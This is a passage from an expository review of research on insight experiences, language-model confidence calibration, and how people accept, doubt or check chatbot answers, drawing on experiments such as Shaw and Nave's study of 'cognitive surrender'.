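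A much larger follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), used 15 claims that nobody can settle, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled. In two samples of 1,500 people, those who had an Aha again found the claim truer, but the effects were less than half as large as before (d = 0.23 and 0.25). This time the anagram group as a whole also gave higher ratings than people who saw no anagrams. Ratings were higher even for claims whose anagrams people had failed to solve, so something about the task other than the Aha must also have raised them.

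The researchers excluded anyone in the anagram group who never had an Aha or never solved an anagram, which may have left the groups with different sorts of people. To address this, they gave everyone anagrams in another experiment. Some people unscrambled a word within the claim and rated the claim straight away. Others unscrambled the word on its own, waited ten seconds, then read and rated the claim. The average rating was 6.9 in the first group and 6.0 in the second. In the first group, claims that came with an Aha averaged 7.5 and the rest 6.6. In the second group, the averages were 6.2 and 6.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

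The experiment doesn't show whether people who have already had an Aha about a claim would believe it less after waiting ten seconds. The people who waited hadn't yet seen the claim when they had their Aha, so they had no claim to connect the feeling to.

### Producing wrong insights on purpose

When people had an Aha in the anagram experiments, they had often unscrambled the word correctly. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) produced *false insights*, which are Ahas about wrong solutions. They used *semantic priming*, in which seeing some words makes related words come to mind more easily.

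The method uses pairs of words that share most of their letters, such as GARDENER and ENDANGER. People first tried to memorize ten words related to one word in the pair, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". Then they worked on four anagrams. One was misleading because its letters spelled ENDANGER but the researchers had arranged them to look like GARDENER. When people thought they had a solution, they pressed a key, which made the anagram vanish. They then typed their answer and said whether they had experienced an Aha moment.

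In the first experiment, 150 students had false insights on 37% of the trap anagrams and on 7 to 9% of the others. The false insights felt slightly weaker than the correct ones, with an average intensity of 5.8 out of 10 compared with 6.1. That difference is reliable over many trials but too small to show whether a particular insight is false.

A second experiment, with 150 people online, separated the effect of the word list from that of the misleading arrangement. The table gives the share of trap anagrams that produced a false insight.

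| | Letters arranged to look like the wrong word | Letters in random order |
|---|---|---|
| **Related words studied first** | 24% | 12% |
| **Unrelated words studied first** | 7% | 9% |

The word list and the look of the letters each had little effect alone, but people had many more false insights when the list suggested a wrong word and the letters then seemed to confirm it. We would expect this if the Aha feeling depends on how well an idea fits what a person has in mind. Grimmer and colleagues think the wrong word usually just came to people, but they can't rule out that some had noticed that solutions were often related to the list and guessed accordingly.

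People could have caught this mistake in a few seconds by counting letters, a check that doesn't depend on how convincing "gardener" feels. GARDENER has two Rs and one N, while the anagram had one R and two Ns. But the researchers had encouraged people to work quickly, and the anagram was gone by the time they typed, so they had to count before pressing the key.

Timing can also make a wrong answer seem right. In an experiment by Topolinski and Reber (2010), people accepted a proposed solution more often if it appeared a fraction of a second sooner. Webb and colleagues cite this as evidence that an irrelevant factor can produce the certainty people feel in an Aha moment.

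But the people in that experiment judged solutions and didn't report Ahas. The connection with insight comes from Topolinski and Reber's theory that an Aha is a sudden jump in processing fluency. Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that fluency can explain all of it. They point to the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who was close to tears describing the moment he completed his proof of Fermat's last theorem. The delays in the experiment were also much shorter than the time a chatbot takes to write a paragraph, so the experiment isn't evidence that people would believe a faster chatbot more.

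### Verification as a separate stage

In *The Art of Thought* (1926), Graham Wallas divided creative work into four stages. In *preparation*, a person studies the problem, and in *incubation*, they leave it alone. An answer then appears in a flash, which Wallas called *illumination*. In the last stage, *verification*, the person tests whether the answer is right.

Mathematicians routinely work this way. In 2012, Yitang Zhang was waiting to go to a concert when he saw how to prove a theorem about the gaps between prime numbers. He said he knew immediately that it would work, and then spent several months verifying it. He was right, but other mathematicians had no reason to accept the theorem until they had seen the proof.

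It is harder to say whether people usually verify their insights. Experiments on insight give only indirect evidence, partly because of how they define an Aha. Danek and Wiley told their students that an Aha means being fairly confident in a solution "without having to check it once more", and that a solution they still felt a need to check was not an Aha. Other researchers use similar instructions. Under that definition, people can't report an Aha that they also want to check, so these experiments can't show how often people want to check their insights. The definition also guarantees some of the link between Ahas and confidence, although Laukkonen found the same link when his description of an Aha didn't mention confidence.

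An Aha seems to discourage second thoughts. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, Hedne and colleagues found that people who had an insight about a magic trick were less willing to accept a different solution and tended to stay with similar ones. This agrees with the experiments on first answers, in which people spent less time rethinking the answers that felt more right. When an answer simply appears, there are no reasoning steps to recheck, so the person would have to build an argument for it from scratch.

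An insight could also be a reason to start checking. *Insight and the selection of ideas* (Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, 2023) discusses a proposal by Valueva and colleagues that the Aha signals that a person has probably found a solution, so that they can get ready to verify it. This would make good sense for anyone with limited time, because most ideas aren't worth testing and the ones that arrive with an Aha are right more often than the rest. But the proposal is about what the feeling is for, and doesn't show that people go on to check.

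### Insights from an answer that someone else found

The accuracy rates for insights all come from people who found the answers themselves. A chatbot user may also feel a flash of insight when reading an answer they did not find. Does that feeling make the answer more likely to be correct?

People seem to have Ahas about supplied answers. Wiley and Miller cite studies in which people failed to solve a problem, saw the answer, and reported an Aha. The effect of such answers on belief is less clear. In the lithium experiment, people found claims less true when the computer supplied the missing word than when they unscrambled it themselves. The group that waited for the word found the claims no truer than the group that read them complete. But in the follow-up with claims about free will and justice, people who failed an anagram and then saw the answer gave higher ratings than people who had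 no anagram. None of these experiments used a language model, and none measured how often supplied answers that prompt an Aha are right.

Any conclusion about chatbots is therefore an inference from the Eureka heuristic. Someone trying to solve the "crab", "pine" and "sauce" puzzle may think of "cake" first, then drop it because "pinecake" isn't a word. By the time they think of "apple", they have already rejected some wrong answers, and the Aha partly reflects that search. A reader who is given "apple" hasn't done the search, but they know the words "crabapple", "pineapple" and "applesauce", so they can see at once that the answer works. An Aha should still be informative when readers know enough to test the answer themselves.

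A flash of insight should be much weaker evidence that an answer is true when the reader knows little about the subject. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their bread didn't rise, and it replies that the salt killed the yeast. They have heard that salt is bad for yeast, and the explanation feels right. If the chatbot had blamed old yeast or a cold kitchen, that would probably have felt right too. The reader knows too little for a wrong explanation to contradict anything they know, so the flash of insight can't help them choose between the three.

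A flash of insight is a better guide to truth when the reader has already worked on the problem. A programmer who has spent an hour on a bug may have ruled out the network, the database and the login code. If a chatbot then suggests a cause that explains why all three looked healthy, the suggestion fits many facts that the programmer found independently, and few wrong suggestions would. A colleague who had read only the error message might feel the same flash of insight, but would have far fewer facts to check the suggestion against.

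The chatbot may also have supplied the ideas that its answer seems to fit. Grimmer and colleagues got people thinking about gardening before showing them a word that looked like "gardener". A long reply can do something similar by discussing one possible cause for several paragraphs and then naming it as the answer. The conclusion fits what the reader has in mind, but much of that came from the reply. This comparison is speculative, because solving anagrams and reading explanations are different tasks. If it holds, an Aha at the end of a persuasive reply is weaker evidence than an Aha about an answer that fits what the reader knew before asking.

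## What the wording of a model's answer tells the reader

A chatbot's answer may sound sure or doubtful, be short or long, and include reasons, names and dates. Like ease of reading, these features help a reader tell whether an answer is right only if they differ between right and wrong answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

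A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D. They measured the model's internal confidence as the probability of the letter it chose, relative to the other three. For trivia questions, they had GPT-4o mini give a short answer, then asked it whether that answer was true and used the probability of "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities.

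Each of 122 people then read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped ratings of similar confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the differences. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one.

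| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error in percentage points (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Readers, wording matched to internal confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
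| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to internal confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities contained much information that was missing from their explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at judging the answers.

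### Length, explanation and detail

In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some answers had no explanation and were about 9 words long. Others included a short explanation (24 to 34 words in total, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words). People trusted the answers more when they had an explanation, and more still when it was long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

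The explanations were a poor guide partly because a model can write one to fit whatever level of confidence it is told to express. When asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered their velocity. When the researchers told it to sound sure, it supported this answer with the conservation of momentum. When they told it to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

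Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why ordinary explanations sound too sure. A model that has already written an answer may then write whatever text best fits it. Training on people's preferences may also contribute, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. In either case, the explanation isn't independent evidence that the answer is right. It can still help a reader who can test its steps, as anyone can test a proposed price for the ball.

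There is less evidence about detail. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency, structure and plausible citations, and accepted some well-formed wrong answers. This was a small qualitative study, so it can't show how often that happens.

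Adding detail makes an answer less likely to be entirely right. If an answer contains ten independent details and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. But detail also makes an answer easier to check, because a reader can look up an exact year but has little to look up in "some time ago".

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Stated confidence strongly affected readers' trust. They trusted answers with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. In the second experiment, the researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's internal confidence. To test what would happen if the two agreed, they kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched internal confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" matched 65% to 75%, and "sure" matched anything higher.

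Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap in discrimination between readers and models by a third to two thirds. Calibration also improved for all three models, and readers' confidence in GPT-4o mini's answers was better calibrated than the model's internal confidence. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.65 and calibration error was 20.3 points, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

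Readers also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, but matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. They could tell when an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to choose a better one. Recognising a doubtful answer is much more useful to someone who can look up the correct one.

### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

Researchers can read a model's token probabilities, ask it the same question several times and count how often its answers agree, or ask it to state its confidence as a number. Anyone with a chatbot can use the last two methods.

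Token probabilities are straightforward to use when the answer is a single letter. In free text, the model's probability is spread over different wordings of the same answer and also depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the text before them. When the answers followed the bare question, token probabilities had an average discrimination of 0.57, worse than the 0.70 for the models' stated confidence. When the answers followed the prompt that had originally produced them, the discrimination of token probabilities rose to 0.76. So whether one measure beats the other may depend on how the researchers took the measurement.

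A model can repeat a mistake, so its answers can agree and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models answered each question 50 times. On hard science questions, the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about equally accurate. Newer models do far better on such questions, but their repeated answers still come from the same training and can share the same misconception.

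In a small test of newer models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash the same 99 trivia questions. Discrimination was 0.94 and 0.96 for stated confidence, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for agreement with three further answers. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three further answers repeated the mistake. With so few errors, the exact figures could easily change in a larger test. Rewording the request for a confidence figure moved 4 to 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold.

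### How far to believe a stated number

Results are not usually as good as those on trivia. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the straightforward version of the same test. A user who knew GPT-5.6 Sol's record could correct the calibration by reading its 98% as 82%. That wouldn't help them choose which answers to check, because the model stated 90% confidence or more for nearly all of them.

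Calibration also varies with the subject. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found much larger calibration errors on logic than on trivia. Working through the logic problems raised Claude's error from 34 to 47 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be even larger in research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled about 10% of them. Letting the model choose probably widened the gap, because it was more likely to pick problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

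Some models' stated confidence is misleading. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of open models tended to state higher confidence in invented answers than in correct ones, with discrimination of 0.28 to 0.36. According to *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models and models that do more reasoning generally do better. Newer models don't always do better, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in that comparison, was the worst calibrated of all.

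An update can add to a model's knowledge while making its confidence less reliable. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven open models on new facts and asked them whether they could answer various questions. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at predicting which ones they could answer. One model's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while its discrimination between questions it could and could not answer fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. A calibration test done before an update may therefore be a poor guide to the updated model.

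### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

A model may be less sure of a dissertation title than of a capital city because something in it detects that the title is missing, or only because dissertation titles are obscure, which any outsider could have guessed. Researchers disagree about how much *metacognition*, or knowledge of one's own thinking, language models have. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds conflicting results and no agreed definition.

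Servajean and Servajean measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, leaving aside the question of self-knowledge. Because errors are easier to spot on an easy task, they compare each model with an ideal observer who performs equally well on the same task. GPT-5 and two other models achieved roughly 65 to 90% of the ideal on three simple tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. But a model could do well on this measure just by recognising which sentences are hard for everyone.

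*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested the two explanations by asking 20 models whether they could answer particular questions. If a model's judgement reflects its own abilities, a model that answers yes should be more likely to get the question right than one that answers no. On general-knowledge questions, this correlation was only 0.04, and it disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy. On a maths test, the average judgement of all the models predicted which questions GPT-4o would get right better than GPT-4o's own judgement did (0.74 compared with 0.63).

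When Moran and Whiting compared reasoning models with others on maths, the reasoning models often solved a problem when asked only whether they could, and then reported how it went. These reports seemed to offer some evidence of self-knowledge, and they can be useful to a reader, but they came from working on the problem rather than from a feeling of knowing beforehand.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found some self-knowledge in models' internal activity. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activity or that of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, a model's own activity had no consistent advantage. But models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, which could hide a difference. On factual questions that one model got right and the other wrong, the model's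 own activity was the better predictor by about 5%, but on maths it still had no advantage.

These findings can both be true. A model may have a weak internal signal about whether it knows a particular fact, but its stated confidence may reflect little of that signal. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) supports this. On questions about obscure subjects, models stated slightly higher confidence when they knew the fact, but knowing it explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence. The confidence of GPT-4o and Llama depended more on how famous the subject was than on whether they knew the answer, much as familiar numbers made people think they could recall the answer to a sum.

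The general difficulty of a question helps readers decide what to check, because errors are more likely on hard questions. But it won't reveal an unusual gap in one model's knowledge, and it gives little reason to believe the more confident of two chatbots when they disagree.

### Which cues to use

When judging whether an answer is right, readers should ignore its length, polish, precise-looking detail, warm tone and appeals to authority, as well as the mere presence of an explanation.

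If a model hedges, or gives a different answer when asked again, the reader has some reason to check, and these signs are easy to notice. An obscure subject or a long chain of reasoning is also a reason to check. A confident answer that stays the same when the question is repeated is somewhat more likely to be right, but that isn't enough to justify skipping the check when a mistake would matter.

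A reader has good reason to take a figure such as "95% sure" at face value only if someone has measured how often that version of the model is right when it gives such a figure on similar questions. Figures that are accurate for trivia may be unreliable for a contract or a proof. Without such a measurement, a reader can reasonably use the figures only to decide the order of checking, starting with the answers that have the lowest figures.

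## What happens when people are given a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people respond to a chatbot's mistakes by controlling when it made them. They gave people seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, each with a tempting wrong answer. A chatbot running GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, with hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer on the others. It gave a short explanation either way. People could consult the chatbot or ignore it before typing in their own final answer.

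The first of their three experiments took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The others had one and consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

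People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% without it. Their accuracy, about 51% overall, was only about 5 points higher, which justified some but not all of the 12-point increase in confidence. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot weren't reliably less confident.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of 485 people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those with the limit solved 71.3% of puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%. When the chatbot was right, using it more than made up for the lost time, although people who chose to use it may have differed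 from the rest. People followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it, so the limit didn't make them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who had neither rewards nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, it's unclear which helped.

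| Puzzles answered correctly (%) | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Rewards and feedback raised scores in every column, including the one with no chatbot. People who received them still scored about 19 points lower with a wrong chatbot than when working alone, compared with about 12 points lower for people without rewards or feedback. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback made the drop smaller. People who try harder solve more puzzles by themselves, so they have more right answers to lose when the chatbot is wrong.

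### How much of this is "cognitive surrender"?

Shaw and Nave explain these results by *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting a system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands over part of a task but stays in charge of it, as when doing a sum on a calculator. Across the three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, people followed the chatbot's answer in 73.2% of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong. Shaw and Nave count these cases as surrender. Participants rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

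These counts don't show how people arrived at their answers. A person who thinks of 10 cents, asks the chatbot and gets the same answer counts as having surrendered, even though the chatbot changed nothing. This must have happened often, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier test by Hagendorff and colleagues in which 455 people answered puzzles of this kind. They gave the tempting answer 55% of the time and the right one 38%, so nearly nine in ten of their mistakes were the tempting answer.

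In the first experiment, people with access to a wrong chatbot were 14.3 percentage points less accurate than people with no chatbot. If the chatbot affected only the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted it, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. So out of 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot, about 80 ended in the wrong answer, but the person would otherwise have been right in only about 27. This rough estimate suggests that the chatbot did real harm, but led people astray in far fewer than 79.8% of consultations.

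The chatbot's error rate was also unusually high. It was wrong on half of the puzzles, whereas GPT-4 had already got 96% of such puzzles right in the test by Hagendorff and colleagues. Even so, people did slightly better with Shaw and Nave's chatbot than without it. At the rates in the first experiment, a chatbot would need to be right only about 36% of the time for people to do as well with it as without it. If it were right 96% of the time, they would get about 69% of the puzzles right. The experiments therefore give no reason to avoid chatbots for puzzles like these, although they show that people catch few of the errors.

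Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy. Their participants didn't know how often the chatbot would be wrong, and those used to good answers from chatbots had reason to accept its replies. But these puzzles take seconds to check, and people caught twice as many errors when they had rewards and feedback, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer could probably have found the mistake. Whether they should have tried depends on how much a right answer was worth to them, which in the first experiment was very little.

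The choice of task also limits the conclusions. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) notes that several studies attribute much of the variation in scores on these puzzles to numerical or other cognitive ability, and that the classic puzzles are now too familiar. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test resisted wrong answers better, but they may have just been better at arithmetic. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers, which is harder to explain by skill at arithmetic.

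### Wrong answers that people would not have given

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent test. The researchers avoided the problem of tempting answers by starting from what each person already believed. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. An AI adviser later disputed the correct answer each student had been most confident in (95% confident on average). Some students saw only a one-line message naming the wrong answer, and 17% of them switched to it. Others discussed the question with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to be as persuasive as possible, and 42% switched.

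Before this, the same adviser had advised each student on four other questions and had been either right on all four or wrong on all four. Some students learned the correct answer after each question. Among those who had conversations and got this feedback, 67% switched if the adviser had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance, so four wrong answers did not make these students detectably more cautious.

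In an earlier experiment without feedback, students said afterwards that the always-wrong chatbot had made more errors than the always-right one. But it had changed their minds almost as often (89% compared with 90%).

When students felt sure of their answers, a chatbot that disagreed with them was more persuasive if it was right. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, before the chatbot had any track record, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions students were least sure of, which are the kind people are most likely to take to a chatbot, true arguments worked no better than false ones.

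These figures don't apply directly to ordinary chatbots, which aren't usually meant to persuade people of something false. The students also got only 49% of the questions right at the start, which is what guessing would give, so some of the right answers they gave up may have been lucky guesses. Still, these results can't be due to students giving answers they would have given anyway.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

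A person who doesn't know an answer can also decline to give one. Shaw and Nave didn't measure this, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that did, with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or say they didn't know.

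In the first two experiments, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. When they could ask for advice, they declined only 6% and 3%. In the next three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the fourth and fifth experiments, the researchers also reminded people of the payments at every question, and in the fifth, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

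| | Declined, no AI (%) | Declined, with AI (%) | Correct, no AI (%) | Correct, with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, no money | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Third experiment, money | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Fourth experiment, no money | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Fourth experiment, money | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Fifth experiment, no money | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Fifth experiment, money | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

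In the fourth experiment, people were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than usual, even though saying it more often would have saved them money. At the rates in that experiment, someone without advice would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, while someone with access to it would lose about 36 cents.

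Only the third experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people who had no AI advice and 75.9 for people who could get it. People who declined the advice presumably gave low ratings, but there were too few of them to explain a gap that large.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They stood to win or lose 10 cents on each answer, so answering made money on average whenever their chance of being right was above 50%. Anyone who thought the AI was right about most films had good reason to answer. Declining less often isn't in itself a mistake when people have what looks like useful new information. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that nobody has tested whether the drop in "I don't know" answers is as large when the advice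 is usually right. Several newer models they tried often got these questions right, except for the hardest one.

When no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without advice and 9.2% when they could get advice from the AI. The advice must have replaced some answers that people knew or could have worked out, because the share of right answers would have stayed the same if the AI had only filled in answers people would have left blank.

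### When advice improves the result

People can also gain from AI advice without losing track of their own ability. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In their second experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to plan two of the events with or without advice from ChatGPT. They measured accuracy as the share of steps in a reference plan that each person included. People with the advice included 55.5% of the steps, compared with 43.5% for people without it.

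Before planning each event, people rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. Those who were more confident in themselves produced more complete plans, and getting advice didn't detectably change this link. Confidence in the AI didn't predict how complete a plan was.

Shaw and Nave's results don't contradict the improvement, because their participants also did better when the chatbot was right. ChatGPT's advice on planning a camping trip was mostly good, and copying it made a plan more complete. But the researchers had secretly removed three important steps from the advice for each event. People who got the advice included 17.9% of those steps, compared with 24.7% for people who planned alone. The advice therefore improved the plans overall but made people more likely to miss the steps it left out, a milder version of what happened with the puzzles.

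The findings about confidence differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Colombatto and colleagues measured discrimination, meaning whether more confident people made better plans. Shaw and Nave's rise from 65.3% to 77.0% is a change in average confidence, which affects calibration. Advice can make everybody more confident and still leave the more capable people more confident than the rest. In addition, the confidence ratings that predicted good plans came before anyone saw the advice, so the advice couldn't have distorted them.

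Choosing to get advice may also matter. In Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, 200 people decided whether to ask for advice, and did so for 81% of the events. When people used advice, the more self-confident ones made slightly less complete plans. They may have copied less of a detailed answer, which would lower a score based on the number of steps, so the result doesn't necessarily mean they judged the advice badly.

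People can do better on a task with a language model's help and still overestimate how well they did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 people, on logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people with a language model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison group but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Koch suggests that people judge their ability partly by the quality of what they produce, even when much of that quality comes from the model.

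### Taking on a system's confidence

People may also adopt the system's level of confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict other people's incomes. Everyone made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI that stated its confidence as a percentage, and then another 40 alone. With the AI, people's confidence in their own predictions moved toward its stated confidence. This effect persisted in the final 40 predictions. It was smaller for people who learned after each prediction whether it was right.

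Some of this is reasonable. If a well-calibrated system gives an answer with 90% confidence, a person who adopts it should be about 90% confident too. But that can't justify the effect in the last 40 predictions, when people worked alone and the AI's confidence had no bearing on whether they were right. Li and colleagues think imitation may be responsible, because people who make decisions together also drift toward similar levels of confidence.

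The effect may not last in every task. Colombatto and colleagues found that people gained some confidence in themselves just after receiving advice, but were no more confident than the others when they later planned another event alone. These participants received advice for only two events and saw no confidence figures, whereas Li and colleagues' participants saw 40 confidence figures. Li and colleagues' AI gave percentages for simple predictions, so it is also unclear how strongly a chatbot's assured tone would affect people.

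When people take their confidence from a chatbot, it is harder for them to choose what to check. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer, and were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. Their ratings still predicted accuracy to some extent, since a rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right. But someone who looked up only the answers that seemed doubtful would have had little chance of singling out the errors that came from the chatbot. A reader's estimate of how well they know a subject may be more useful if they make it before reading the answer, which could influence it.

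## Who checks answers, and whether they check the right ones

People can't check every answer, so it matters whether they check the ones that are wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied how people choose what to check by recording the web pages they visited while a chatbot helped them with a quiz.

The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer and source links from a chatbot running GPT-4.1. The chatbot was right on three randomly chosen questions and wrong on the other three. People could ask it more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot. They had agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the pages they opened.

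Most people checked either every answer or none. 82 people visited ordinary websites (anything other than chatbots and AI search summaries) for all six questions, 63 never visited one, and 54 did so for some questions but not others. For every question, between 62% and 64% of people opened an outside page, AI or not. They were not detectably more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong.

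When the researchers asked people how they had decided whether to trust an answer, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, and a common one was that the answer sounded wrong. If that feeling guided their checking, it didn't direct them toward the answers that were incorrect.

The participants had few clues about which answers to check, though. The researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to have a similar structure, and both kinds had working links. All six questions were also hard, so people had no easy ones they could safely skip checking. Checking everything was a good policy here because half of the answers were wrong. A quiz that mixed easy and hard questions would better test whether people save their checking for the hard ones.

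### Trust, familiarity and habit

People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check answers by visiting an ordinary website. When trust was one standard deviation higher (roughly the step from average to fairly high), the odds of a visit were about 15 times lower. More trusting people were also more likely to message the chatbot, so some may have checked its answers by asking it again.

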